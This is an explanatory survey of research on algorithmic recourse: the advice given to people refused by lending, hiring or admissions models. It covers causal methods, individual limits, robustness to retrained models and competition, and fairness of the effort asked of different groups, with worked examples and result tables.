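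One objection to recourse is that it distracts from the insecurity that makes a refusal so damaging, and adds work for people who have the least time and money. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that a society can address both, and that recourse already exists but is unevenly shared, as when wealthy people pay lawyers to get parking tickets cancelled. That inequality is a good reason to extend recourse to more people, but it only partly answers the objection, because the applicant still has to do the work. If nothing she can change would reverse the refusal, advice won't help her until the lender changes the model or makes an exception.

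### When each person has different limits

Most methods still rely on rules that apply to everyone. The 2026 method of Markou and colleagues, for example, requires that age never falls and that any increase in education comes with an increase in age. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people also have limits of their own. These limits can be hard, meaning that a person cannot change a feature, or soft, meaning that she finds it harder to change than others.

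They used artificial loan data modelled on the German credit data set, with four features that people in general can change: income, savings, loan size and loan duration. For each simulated person, they picked at random which of the four that person could change. They then compared two solvers, both of which account for how changing one feature affects others. The exact solver searches a grid of possible actions for each person and accepts a counterfactual as plausible only if a model of the data rates it at least as likely as the person's present profile. The learned solver, iCARMA, is a set of neural networks that produces advice without a new search for each person.

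| Features the person can change | Exact solver: valid | Learned solver: valid | Learned solver: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | over 99% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | over 99% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

The exact solver gives no valid advice when every counterfactual that would change the decision is implausible. The learned solver can still return one of these, because its training penalises implausible results without forbidding them, and the penalty for leaving the decision unchanged can be larger. When it has few features to work with, it therefore tends to return a profile that the classifier approves but that is less common than the person's own.

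The learned solver's share of plausible advice is close to the exact solver's share of valid advice in every row. This suggests that the learned solver finds few good options that the exact one missed. Most of its additional advice seems to be the kind that the exact solver rejects.

Some of that advice could still be useful, since an uncommon profile can be easy to reach. When Budde and colleagues removed the plausibility requirement, the exact solver found valid advice for more people, though the share still fell as their limits tightened. So the 22% understates how many people could get approved by changing one feature.

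The average distance of valid advice rose only from 0.057 to 0.077 as the number of changeable features fell from four to one. This average excludes people without valid advice, so a lender that tracked only this figure would hardly notice the problem.

The limits in this study were simulated, not stated by real applicants, so the results show how quickly options disappear as limits accumulate but not how many applicants can change only one or two features. Real limits may also occur together in ways that random selection misses. For example, an illness can reduce someone's income and use up her savings at the same time. In a test on real records from Give Me Some Credit, randomly simulated limits reduced the learned solver's valid advice from 88% to 75%.

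Budde and colleagues also simulated people who ranked the four features by difficulty without ruling any out. The exact solver's validity stayed at 96%, but between 39% and 49% of people were still advised to change the feature they had ranked hardest, compared with 61% without the rankings. The figure depended on how steeply the penalty for changing a feature rose with its difficulty. Someone who ranks income as hardest because she cannot raise it may still be told to raise it. A lender's form therefore needs to let people mark a feature as impossible to change, separately from ranking its difficulty.

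### One target or several

This raises the question of whether a lender should give applicants a single target at all. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) compares a counterfactual with reason codes, which list the most important features in order. US credit law already requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, usually no more than four.

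The participants played career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. A linear model made the decisions. Every student needed at least three more stars, and participants could recommend up to four courses over three semesters. They earned a larger bonus the sooner the student could reapply successfully. Half the participants' tasks came with a counterfactual that named a target for each skill, and half with a list of the three most important skills.

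The model had no data on the course timetable. The student could reach the counterfactual in two semesters in some tasks but needed three in others, although another combination of courses would have worked in two.

| | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful reapplications | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters needed, timetable suits the counterfactual | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters needed, timetable does not suit it | 2.90 | 2.47 |

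The table covers the 100 people who passed the attention checks, and the semester figures are averages over successful reapplications. The difference in success was not significant, but both differences in time were. Most participants followed the counterfactual closely even when it delayed the student. When given reason codes, more participants worked around the timetable, for instance by choosing courses in the second most important skill. Yet 74% said they preferred the counterfactual.

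The experiment shows that a precise target can lead people away from a better plan when the system lacks a relevant fact. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Upadhyay and colleagues designed the timetables to create the conflict. The task also suited reason codes, because with only four skills, a list of three reveals the whole order of importance, and participants knew that more stars were always better. A lender's model may use dozens of features, and an applicant given a reason such as "length of employment" can't tell from it how much longer would be enough, or even whether longer is better.

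In another experiment, participants who saw two counterfactuals succeeded more often than those who saw reason codes, but still took longer when the timetable was unfavourable. Adding the relative weight of each skill to the reason codes made no significant difference.

Each student had seven combinations of courses that would have worked within the three semesters. A list of all seven would have let participants pick the fastest, but Upadhyay and colleagues excluded explanations that reveal the complete rule because companies are unlikely to provide them. An applicant could get some of the same benefit from a tool that checks her own plans before she starts. Barocas and colleagues mention one from the credit website Credit Karma that estimates how various changes would affect a person's credit score. But they warn that someone who tests enough plans could reconstruct the lender's model.

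## Does following the advice change the outcome?

An applicant can follow a recommendation fully and still be refused again. One change may cause others that the search did not account for, the lender may have retrained its model, or more people may be competing for the same loans. She may also get the loan and then struggle to repay it, if following the advice raised her score without improving her finances.

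### When one change causes another

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income plus twice their savings reaches 100, in thousands of pounds. An applicant earns 50 and has savings of 20, so she scores 90. She can ask for a raise but has no other way to add to her savings. A search that treats features as independent keeps her savings at 20 and tells her to earn 10 more. But she will save part of any raise. Suppose her savings follow the equation

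savings = 0.3 × income + 5

A raise of 6.25 then adds 1.875 to her savings, and her score becomes 56.25 + 2 × 21.875 = 100. The raise in the first calculation was 60% larger than she needed.

The equation belongs to a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on other features and on unobserved causes. The 5 stands for everything else that affects this applicant's savings, such as thrift or an old inheritance, and would be different for another person. A causal graph shows an arrow from each cause to its effects, without the formulas. An intervention replaces one equation and keeps the rest. For example, a raise sets income to a new value, and the savings equation then determines her new savings. A gift of £5,000 would raise her savings without changing her salary, even though the two are correlated across the population.

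Predicting what an intervention does to one person takes three steps, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction: infer the unobserved causes from her present data. Here, 20 − 0.3 × 50 = 5.
2. Action: replace the equation for the feature she changes. Her income is now 56.25.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on it. Her savings become 0.3 × 56.25 + 5 = 21.875.

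Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, built the search for advice around this calculation. They look for the set of actions A that minimises

cost(A; x), subject to f(x_A) giving the desired decision

where x_A is the profile that results once the effects of A have worked through the model. Earlier methods minimised the distance between two profiles, and the results can differ. In one of their examples, someone earns $75,000, has $25,000 in the bank and saves 30% of any raise. The lender requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. The nearest counterfactual adds $5,000 to the balance. The cheapest action is a $10,000 raise, which adds $3,000 to the balance by itself. The raise changes both features, but only the raise counts as effort, and on a scale that divides each change by the feature's range it costs about half as much.

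Ignoring causes can also make advice fail. The applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £5,000 needs a score of 30, calculated as income minus three times debt, in thousands of pounds. Suppose the better-paid job requires a car, and every extra £1,000 of income brings £200 of new debt. A £15,000 raise then adds £3,000 of debt, so her score rises by 6 points instead of 15, and the lender refuses her again. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing just the features a counterfactual names is guaranteed to produce it only if those features don't affect any others.

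In a test on the German credit data, non-causal advice for 50 refused people required more effort on average than causal advice, by 39% when the lender used logistic regression and 65% when it used a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the non-causal advice amounted to waiting six years. The causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which the causal model predicted would also shorten his repayment period from 24 months to 22. These savings depend on linear equations fitted to the data, and on a measure of effort that is still an L1 distance, applied only to the features a person acts on. If the equations are right, the causal search can never do worse, because it considers every feasible action that the non-causal approach could propose.

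Besides protected and free features, there also needs to be a third category for features that a person can change only indirectly. An applicant cannot set her credit score, for example, but it changes when she pays off debt, so a search should neither choose its value nor hold it fixed.

Actions can be hard or soft interventions. A hard intervention overrides a feature's usual causes, as when a farmer puts a crop in a climate-controlled greenhouse. A soft intervention adds to them, as when someone borrows from her family and keeps saving as before. Suppose the applicant with savings of 20 gets a raise of 5 and a gift of 1. If the gift adds to her usual saving, she ends up with 22.5 in savings and a score of exactly 100. A program that treated the gift as fixing her savings at 21 would predict a score of 97 and wrongly reject the plan.

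### Codes that stand for actions

The numbers in a VAE's code have no fixed meaning, so an applicant cannot work out what to do from a short step in its latent space. In *Counterfactual Explanations as Interventions in Latent Space*, Crupi, Castelnovo and colleagues (2021) propose CEILS, a method whose latent space represents the unobserved causes. For each feature that has causes in the causal graph, they train a model to predict the feature from those causes, and the code is the difference between the actual and predicted values. For a feature without causes in the graph, such as age, the code is the feature itself.

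The applicant who earns 50 and has savings of 20 gets the code (50, 5). To test a new code, CEILS computes the features from it in causal order and passes them to the lender's classifier. Any existing search method can run on these codes. Changing her code to (56.25, 5) gives an income of 56.25 and savings of 21.875, which the lender approves. The L1 distance is 6.25 between the two codes and 8.125 between the two records, because the latent distance includes only the change she makes to her income and not the resulting rise in savings.

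Each step acts as a soft intervention. If a feature can change only as a result of others, CEILS keeps that feature's code fixed but lets its value change. The full code has one number per feature, so it doesn't compress the data as a VAE does. The causal equations alone don't stop a search from choosing a combination of codes that no real person has.

A simpler procedure would find an ordinary counterfactual first and then use the causal model to work out the actions that lead to it. The ordinary search proposed an income of 60 and savings of 20, or the code (60, 2). To match that profile, the applicant would have to earn 10 more and then get rid of the 3 that she would otherwise save. If the lender allows only actions that increase savings, she cannot reach the profile. Crupi and colleagues therefore apply the constraints during the search, while other options are still available.

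### When nobody knows the equations

Lenders rarely have a reliable causal graph, let alone the equations. CEILS learns the equations from data, but it needs the graph in advance and assumes that no hidden factor affects two features at once. Suppose family wealth raises both income and savings. A regression could then find that each extra pound of income goes with 30 pence of savings, when a raise adds only 10 pence per pound. The applicant who gets a raise of 6.25 then scores 97.5 and is refused, because she needed a raise of about 8.3.

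Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee its result without knowing the true equations relating the features, no matter how much data they have or what kind. A simpler example than theirs shows why. Suppose half of all people pass a test, whether or not they take a course. The course might have no effect on anyone, or it might reverse everyone's result, so that those who would have failed pass and those who would have passed fail. In either case, a randomised trial would find a 50% pass rate both with and without the course. But for someone who has just failed without the course, taking it is useless in the first case and certain to work in the second.

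Their response is to replace the guarantee with a probability. One approach assumes that the unobserved causes add normally distributed noise, and averages over many equations that fit the data. It then requires the classifier's expected output to exceed the threshold by a margin:

E[h(x_A)] ≥ 0.5 + γ · SD[h(x_A)]

Here h is the classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1, and SD is its standard deviation across the possible results of the action. With γ = 1 and an SD of 0.1, the expected output has to reach 0.6, so advice with less certain results needs a larger margin.

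The other approach makes no assumption about the form of the equations and estimates the average effect of an action on people who resemble the applicant in the features that the action doesn't affect. In the course example, it would give a 50% chance of passing, which is as specific as the trial data allow. On artificial and partly artificial loan data, both approaches gave more reliable advice than methods that relied on a single estimate of the equations. Both still assume that the graph is correct. Karimi and colleagues think that experts can often draw such a graph. This is more plausible for age, loan size and repayment period than for a lender's full list of features.

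### Accepted but no better qualified

Even a perfect causal model of the features can lead to bad advice if the search looks only for actions that change the model's decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that turns away visitors who are likely to have Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops, and the model might then let him in, but he would be just as infectious. A vaccination would lower his actual risk. The paper uses "gaming" for an action that changes only the prediction and "improvement" for one that changes the underlying condition.

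Their method looks for the cheapest action a for which

P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 means that the person really is qualified, do(a) means that she carries out the action, and γ is the chance of improvement that the method demands. It recommends changes only to causes of Y. The causal search of Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera puts the model's decision in place of Y, so it can still recommend the cough drops.

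A person who improves also needs the model to notice. Suppose the model's average score for people who follow the advice equals their chance of improvement, γ, and that it accepts anyone with a score above t. If a share η of them are accepted, their scores are at most 1 and the others' at most t, so γ can be no higher than η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t)

With a threshold of 0.5, a 95% chance of improvement guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 90%. A 75% chance guarantees only 50%.

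König and colleagues compared the methods on four artificial or partly artificial data sets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. In the three where gaming was possible and easy, almost nobody improved by following ordinary counterfactuals or causal advice aimed at changing the decision. One of these data sets predicted programming skill from features such as a university degree and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. Both methods produced only advice to polish GitHub profiles. The improvement-focused advice was to get a degree or gain experience, which took more effort.

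The original models accepted most people who followed advice from any of the methods. Other models with similar accuracy, trained on the same data, were unlikely to accept people who had followed the ordinary or decision-focused advice. However, they accepted almost as many of those who had followed the improvement-focused advice as the original models did. The experiments assumed correct causal knowledge.

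An applicant might reasonably prefer to game the model rather than become better qualified, if gaming is easier and gets her the job. König and colleagues reply that an employer who guarantees acceptance to applicants who game the model commits itself to decisions it knows are wrong. Without a guarantee, her effort may be wasted if the employer adopts a new model. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified against a system whose purpose is objectionable.

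A harder case is someone the model has misjudged. An experienced programmer whose work has never been public may be refused a job for lack of GitHub activity. She doesn't need a degree, and publishing code she has already written would give the employer accurate information about her. A rule that advice may only change causes of the outcome would exclude this, because it doesn't distinguish between showing a skill and faking it. She may do better to contest the decision than to seek recourse.

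### Advice that invalidates itself

If many people follow the same advice, their new applications become part of the data for the next model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies when this makes the advice stop working. For example, applicants advised to increase their GitHub activity can use tools that create daily activity automatically. If enough of them do, activity stops predicting skill, and a retrained model ignores it. The paper calls advice performatively valid if everyone who would be accepted by the original model after following it would also be accepted by the best possible retrained model, however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

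They prove that, without hidden common causes, advice can fail this test for only two reasons. It may tell people to change effects of what the model predicts, such as GitHub activity, which is an effect of skill. Even if it tells them to change only causes, the advice or the decision may still depend on those effects.

In their example of the second, less obvious possibility, half of all applicants have a degree. Of these, 55% are qualified, compared with 45% of the others. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are active. The model accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so it accepts every degree holder and refuses people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

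If all the refused people now get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified, because their lack of activity was a sign of low autonomy, an unobserved trait that a degree does not change. If they make up a fifth of the new data, the share of degree holders who are qualified falls from 55% to about 43%. A model retrained on this data refuses everyone with a degree, including people who already had one.

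A method that required at least a 50% chance of improvement for each person would not have recommended the degree, since their individual chance was 18%. A method that used only the average effect would have recommended it, because 55% of people would be qualified if everyone had a degree. Relying on less detailed causal knowledge can therefore do harm even when the causal graph is correct.

König and colleagues identify common conditions under which advice to change only causes stays valid. One is that the unobserved causes take new random values before the next decision, as when a patient's mood varies from day to day. Another is that the new record contains as much information about the unobserved causes as the old one did, which is true for many standard equations, including linear ones with additive noise.

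The researchers also ran simulations in which a third of the new training data came from people who had followed the advice. In a college admissions setting based on real data, retraining reduced the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary or decision-focused causal advice by nearly 80%. Retraining did not change the rate for people who had followed improvement-focused advice, either in this setting or in the five artificial ones. The size of the drop reflects a severe test, though, because each setting had one cause and one effect, and the researchers made the effect easier to change, so ordinary and decision-focused causal advice always targeted it.

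### Several models that are almost equally accurate

A lender can also replace its model for reasons unrelated to the advice. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals tend to hold up better under a new model than the smallest changes do, but they are farther from the applicant's original record. In their work on predictive multiplicity, Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that if a generative model reproduces every record perfectly, the distance for realistic advice is less than twice that of the smallest change. They expect the difference to be larger in practice because real generative models make errors.

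Even with a perfect generative model, the factor of two cannot hold for all valid advice. Suppose everyone's debt is exactly half their income, and a lender approves people whose income minus 1.9 times debt is at least 5, in thousands of pounds. An applicant who earns 90 and owes 45 scores 4.5, and would be approved after paying off about £260 of debt. But the nearest approved record with debt at half of income has an income of 100 and a debt of 50, which is more than 50 times as far away by L1 distance.

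Pawelczyk and colleagues also bound the average distance a person must move to be approved by both of two models. The bound depends on how differently the models score the people they refuse and on the errors they make in refusing them, not directly on overall accuracy. The distance can therefore vary widely even between models with the same error rate.

Satisfying two models can require a larger change than satisfying either one. Suppose one model would approve an applicant if her income rose by 3, and the other if her savings rose by 4. With Euclidean distance, a change of length 4 is enough to satisfy either model alone, but satisfying both takes a change of length √(3² + 4²) = 5.

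Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looks for one change that satisfies a whole set of models h₁ to h_n within a budget δ:

minimise over x′ the largest ℓ(h_i(x′), 1), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ δ

The loss ℓ falls as a model's score rises, so the search raises the lowest of the models' scores as far as the budget allows. In each round, it finds the best change for a weighted mixture of the models, then gives more weight to those that still score the person low. The models can be of different kinds, such as linear models and neural networks.

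The table gives results for 24 linear models on the German credit data. The budget was 2, measured as Euclidean distance after scaling each feature by its standard deviation. The test included people whom at least half of the models had refused.

| Requirement | Success within the budget |
|---|---|
| Approval by one model, averaged over the 24 | 92.5% |
| Approval by every model, with a separate change for each | 64.4% |
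| Approval by every model after the same change | 57.2% |

Jabbari's method found a change that worked for all the models in 57.1% of cases, which was nearly every case where such a change existed. Most of the drop from 92.5% came from people who couldn't get the desired outcome from at least one of the models, even when that model was considered alone. With a budget of 5, the success rate rose to 99.7%.

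These figures apply only to models included in the search. Jabbari also tested the advice on 50 new models and counted it as successful only if it worked on all 50. On the German data with a budget of 5, the success rate hardly changed, at 99%. On Give Me Some Credit, it fell from 100% to zero. *ElliCE*, which guards against a continuous region of models, reached 99% on Give Me Some Credit, but it had an advantage because the new models came from the same region. For neural networks, the smallest change that worked on 12 known models almost never worked on all 50 new ones, because stopping exactly at the boundary of several models leaves no more room for error than stopping at the boundary of one.

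Approval by all 50 new models is a much stricter test than an applicant needs to pass, since the lender will probably replace its model with only one. Even if the result is zero, an applicant could still have a high chance of approval by most of the new models. To decide how much extra effort to make, an applicant would need to know the chance of approval by a single new model.

### A fixed number of places

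If a lender or university has a limited number of places, the score needed for acceptance can rise even when the model stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four candidates for two places. The lowest accepted score is 0.51, and the two rejected candidates are told to reach it. Both do, but when they reapply they compete with two new candidates, one of whom has a higher score, so one of the reapplicants is rejected again.

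Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studies advice that anticipates the higher threshold. The system chooses whom to advise and what score each person should aim for, and minimises

C − λV

C is the average cost over everyone who was initially refused, including those whose effort fails. V is the share of them who get a place after the threshold moves, and λ sets how much V counts relative to C. People advised to reach only the old threshold made an effort, but their overall acceptance rate hardly rose.

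In one test on census income data, places were available for 40% of people. Raising each person's budget from 0.25 to 1.5 increased validity from 9.6% to 51.4% and the average cost from 0.05 to 1.11. A simpler policy that gave everyone the same target achieved about the same validity at a cost of 0.61. Personal targets achieved the highest validity in other tests, but often required people to use almost their whole budget.

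The number of places did not change, so the refused applicants who got in displaced people who had originally been accepted. The initially refused made up about 60% of the population. If 51.4% of them got in, they took about 31 of every 40 places, and roughly three-quarters of the people originally accepted lost theirs. In Jabbari's model, those people keep competing but do nothing to improve their scores. If they also improved their scores, the threshold would rise further and the refused would gain less from the same effort.

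Advising fewer people can therefore be better. In one artificial data set, advising only selected people, rather than everyone who could reach their target, cut the average cost from 0.223 to 0.148, while validity fell only from 14.4% to 13.9%. Most of the reduction was effort that would have led to another refusal. But the people left out did not choose to be excluded, and some might have succeeded.

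When some people don't follow the advice, the outcome changes for those who do. In a test on the German credit data, 31.2% of the people initially refused got a place when everyone followed the advice. When each person had a 50% chance of following it, 20.9% got a place, and the average effort was half as great. The share who got a place fell by only a third, rather than by half, because those who acted faced less competition.

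Ceccon and colleagues account for the time people need to make the recommended changes. They train a program by trial and error in a simulated application process, where candidates may give up, make only some of the changes or wait several rounds before reapplying. The program sets a target score meant to remain sufficient for acceptance for a fixed number of rounds. It has to balance feasibility, the share of refused people who complete the changes and reapply, with reliability, the share of those reapplicants who are accepted.

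Suppose a high target lets 10 of 100 refused people complete the changes, and 9 of them get a place, so reliability is 90%. With a lower target, 40 might complete the changes and 16 get a place, which reduces reliability to 40%. The lower target helps 7 more people, but 24 complete the changes and are still refused, compared with one under the high target. In their simulations, Ceccon and colleagues' method achieved a better balance than existing methods, but the candidates' features had no causal effects on each other.

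### How much extra effort is reasonable?

A longer distance can protect an applicant against a new model or a higher threshold, but it takes more effort even if she never needs that protection. In Jabbari's test with 24 models, a budget of 2 was enough for 57% of people, so asking everyone for a change of length 5 would waste much of their effort. A lender could increase the budget step by step for each person and stop at the first change that leads to approval under all the models, with a margin for models it has not yet trained.

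Someone who can change only one or two features may be unable to reach that margin. For others, whether to aim for it depends on how much they lose if the application fails. If reapplying is free and quick, an applicant can make the smaller change first and continue if the lender refuses. If the change is a two-year degree, she has more reason to want a margin before she starts, or to choose a different plan.

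The lender can also take on the risk that its model will change by contractually promising approval to applicants who follow the advice, as Wachter and colleagues suggested. This protects applicants without requiring extra effort from them. The promise is safest for the lender when the advice makes people more likely to repay, since otherwise the lender is promising to make bad loans. If the number of loans is fixed, the lender would have to reserve some for returning applicants, who would then displace others.

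If the lender makes no promise, it can still tell applicants their chances of acceptance. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup recommend giving people this probability and naming the group it applies to. An applicant might then learn that at least 90% of people with her age and occupation would be accepted after a given change. That figure should also account for retraining and competition, because the lender will judge her by the criteria in place when she applies after making the change.

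## Do different groups face the same effort?

A lender could give every refused applicant advice that works and still ask much more of women than of men. Researchers check for this by comparing the effort required of groups defined by a legally protected characteristic. Most measure effort by distance, so the doubts about distance also apply to their results.

### Average distance among refused applicants

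Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, average the distance to the decision boundary over the refused members of each group. The unfairness is the difference between the two averages:

|r(G₁) − r(G₂)|

Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, made a similar comparison and called the average distance for a group its burden. They search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most promising candidates. According to *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), the algorithm scores each candidate by 1 divided by its distance from the person. The search therefore also produces the distances needed to compare groups.

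Such a comparison can reveal a difference between groups that have the same approval rate. Suppose incomes in two groups are normally distributed around £40,000, with a standard deviation of £5,000 in group A and £10,000 in group B. A lender that approves everyone who earns at least £40,000 approves half of each group. In a normal distribution, people below the mean are on average about 0.8 standard deviations below it, so refused members of group A need about £4,000 more on average, and those of group B about £8,000. The example follows one in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020), which points out that such a lender passes several standard fairness tests.

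Gupta and colleagues reduce the difference in effort between groups by penalising it when they train the classifier. They change the classifier because a lender cannot remove the difference by choosing recommendations that take equal effort. Some people would then get harder advice than they need, and they could take an easier route if they found one. On four data sets, the penalty reduced the difference by 51% to 100% on the training data. On new data, the reduction was 0% to 29% for linear classifiers and 23% to 55% for more flexible ones. Accuracy fell by at most 1%.

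Equal distances can also come with advice that later reverses. In one simulation in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (Bell, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024), people at first had to increase one feature to be accepted. After 15 rounds with this training method, they had to decrease both features, so anyone who had followed the early advice would have moved the wrong way.

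Critics say that equalising distance lowers the standard for disadvantaged people. Gupta and colleagues reply that this assumes the original standard was right. Their reply is good if the lender's past decisions were biased, but weaker if the threshold accurately separates people who will repay from people who won't, because lowering it would then give some borrowers loans they cannot afford.

### Comparing people who resemble each other

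In *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler (2022) start from one person and find others with similar data. They divide the average effort required of those in her group by the average for those in the other group. A ratio of 1 means equal effort. They calculate effort using the causal search of Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera.

In the German credit data, with groups defined by sex, the ratio for the disadvantaged group was about 1.3 over the whole data set. It rose to about 3 when the comparison covered only the most similar fifth of the data. Such ratios are unstable in small neighbourhoods, but the result suggests that an average over a whole group can hide large differences between similar people.

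Average effort also leaves out people who have no way to get approved. The same omission hid the decline in options in the tests by Budde and colleagues. Raimondi and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the difference between groups in the share of people who have at least one option. They did not need it in their own tests, because the limits on actions were so loose that everyone had one.

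A short distance can be a sign of discrimination. In the same tests, some refused people would have been accepted had they been of the other sex. They needed less effort to change the decision than other refused people, because they were close to the boundary. A lender that narrowly refuses many women because of their sex could therefore report a low average effort for women.

### The same person in another group

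von Kügelgen and colleagues ask whether this person's cost would have been the same had she belonged to another group. They use a causal model to work out what her data would then be, which gives her a hypothetical twin. Their measure is the largest difference between anyone's cost and that of a twin:

max |r(person) − r(twin)|

Suppose a woman in group B earns £30,000, one standard deviation below her group's average. If only her group changed, she would still be one standard deviation below average, but in group A she would earn £35,000. The lender would refuse her in either group, but she needs twice as large a raise in group B.

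Two groups can have the same average distance to approval without meeting this criterion. Suppose a lender approves only people who hold a training certificate. Group A's courses run during the day, and group B's run in the evening. In each group, half the people are free only during the day and half only in the evening. Half of each group therefore has the certificate, and every refused person is one certificate away from approval, so the average distances are equal. But every refused person would have had the certificate had they belonged to the other group.

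The researchers compared several classifiers on artificial data in which features affect each other. The table shows the results for support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Difference in average distance | Largest individual difference in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all features and the group | 89.5% | 1.18 | 2.11 |
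| Trained with Gupta and colleagues' method | 66.8% | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Uses only features the group does not affect | 67.4% | 0.15 | 0 |
| Also uses the unobserved causes of the other features | 89.6% | 1.07 | 0 |

Only the third and fourth classifiers treat each person and their twin alike. The third loses much of its accuracy because it ignores useful features. The fourth keeps its accuracy but needs the unobserved causes, which the researchers knew only because they had generated the data. Its inputs have the same distribution in both groups, and each average covered only 50 refused people, so the difference of 1.07 may come from the small samples.

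The guarantee for the last two also requires that both groups can take the same actions with the same effort. It fails if, for example, the law bars one group from a job or people discourage its members from applying for a qualification.

In a case study on the Adult dataset, the classifier did not receive sex, age or nationality. The largest difference in recourse cost between a person and their counterfactual twin was for a non-American woman aged 38 or over, with a high school education, who worked 25 hours a week without pay. She was advised to work 92 hours a week, at a recourse cost of 67. Her counterfactual twin, an American man in the same age group, had more education and was advised to get a professional degree, at a recourse cost of 5.5.

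These numbers depend heavily on units. The 67 is the number of extra hours worked per week, while education is counted in levels, so a professional degree appears easier than working six more hours a week. Counting education in months of study could shrink the difference or reverse it. Whatever the units, the advice to work 92 hours a week means working more than 13 hours every day.

Changing the classifier does not always help. In the example with equal approval rates, the lender could equalise effort only by approving everyone or no one, so von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest subsidies instead. Scaled to the incomes above, one of their schemes would pay £7,500 to every member of group B who earns less than £32,500. Nobody would cross the £40,000 threshold, so no decision would change, but the average shortfall in group B would fall from about £8,000 to £4,600. The scheme would also be unfair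 within group B, because someone earning £32,000 would end up with more than someone earning £33,000.

### Who has to make the effort?

All these averages cover only people whom the lender refuses. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* that such averages leave out how often each group needs advice. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and the lender refuses 200 people in one and 600 in the other. If the average effort among refused people is 5 in both groups, the usual measure shows no difference. Averaged over all members, however, the effort is 1 per person in the first group and 3 in the second.

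The usual average can also get worse when the lender corrects a mistake. Suppose it refuses three of a group's ten members, who are 1, 5 and 9 points short, then finds an error in the first person's record and approves him. The average distance among the refused rises from 5 to 7, although nobody is worse off. The average over all ten members, counting approved members as zero, falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

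Barrainkua and colleagues go further and count only effort that should have been unnecessary. They define social burden as

average cost for qualified people who are refused × share of qualified people who are refused

For a lender, the qualified are those who would repay. If each group has 500 of them, the lender refuses 50 in one group and 200 in the other, and the average cost is 4, the burdens are 0.4 and 1.6. (The burden associated with *CERTIFAI* includes unqualified people too.)

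A lender could close this gap by wrongly refusing more people in the first group. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore also track the burden of the worst-off group. Their training method, MISOB, tries to reduce it as follows:

1. Train a classifier as usual.
2. For each qualified person it refuses, compute the cost of the recommended change.
3. Give people with higher costs more weight, and train again.
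4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

The weight is 1 + αN · bᵢ/Σb, where bᵢ is the effort required of the person, N is the number of people and α sets how strongly effort affects the weight. With 1,000 people and α at 0.3, someone who accounts for 1% of the total effort gets four times the weight of someone who accounts for none. The method does not need data on anyone's race or sex.

The researchers tested it on Adult with a neural network and three ways of finding counterfactuals. The results for race were:

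| Search method | Worst-off group's burden: before | With MISOB | Difference between groups: before | With MISOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 4.56 | 3.01 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Wachter | 1.28 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| C-CHVAE | 6.25 | 4.03 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The worst-off group's burden fell in all nine comparisons, which covered race, sex and the two combined, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the gap between groups widened in six of the nine, because the better-off group's burden fell more. Whether this is fairer depends on whether a lender should care more about the size of the burden or about equality between groups.

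Much of the improvement came from approving more qualified people rather than from giving easier advice. With Growing Spheres, the highest refusal rate among qualified people in any racial group fell from 73% to 48%, and the burden fell by about the same proportion.

Barrainkua and colleagues also tried a standard correction that adjusts decisions so that qualified people in each group have an equal chance of approval. It raised the worst-off group's burden in eight of the nine comparisons, though results varied widely between runs. When the groups were men and women, it equalized their chances by approving no qualified people of either sex.

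MISOB requires data on who is qualified. The Adult dataset records everyone's income, but a lender's records may cover only past borrowers. In that case, MISOB cannot give more weight to the people the lender has always wrongly refused.

### Combining individual and group fairness

In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) change the advice rather than the classifier. Their program learns by trial and error to suggest up to five changes that people in both groups can choose from. At the individual level, the goal is for similar shares of both groups to find at least one change that works for them. At the group level, the goal is for both groups to have the same number of changes that each work for more than 60% of the people concerned.

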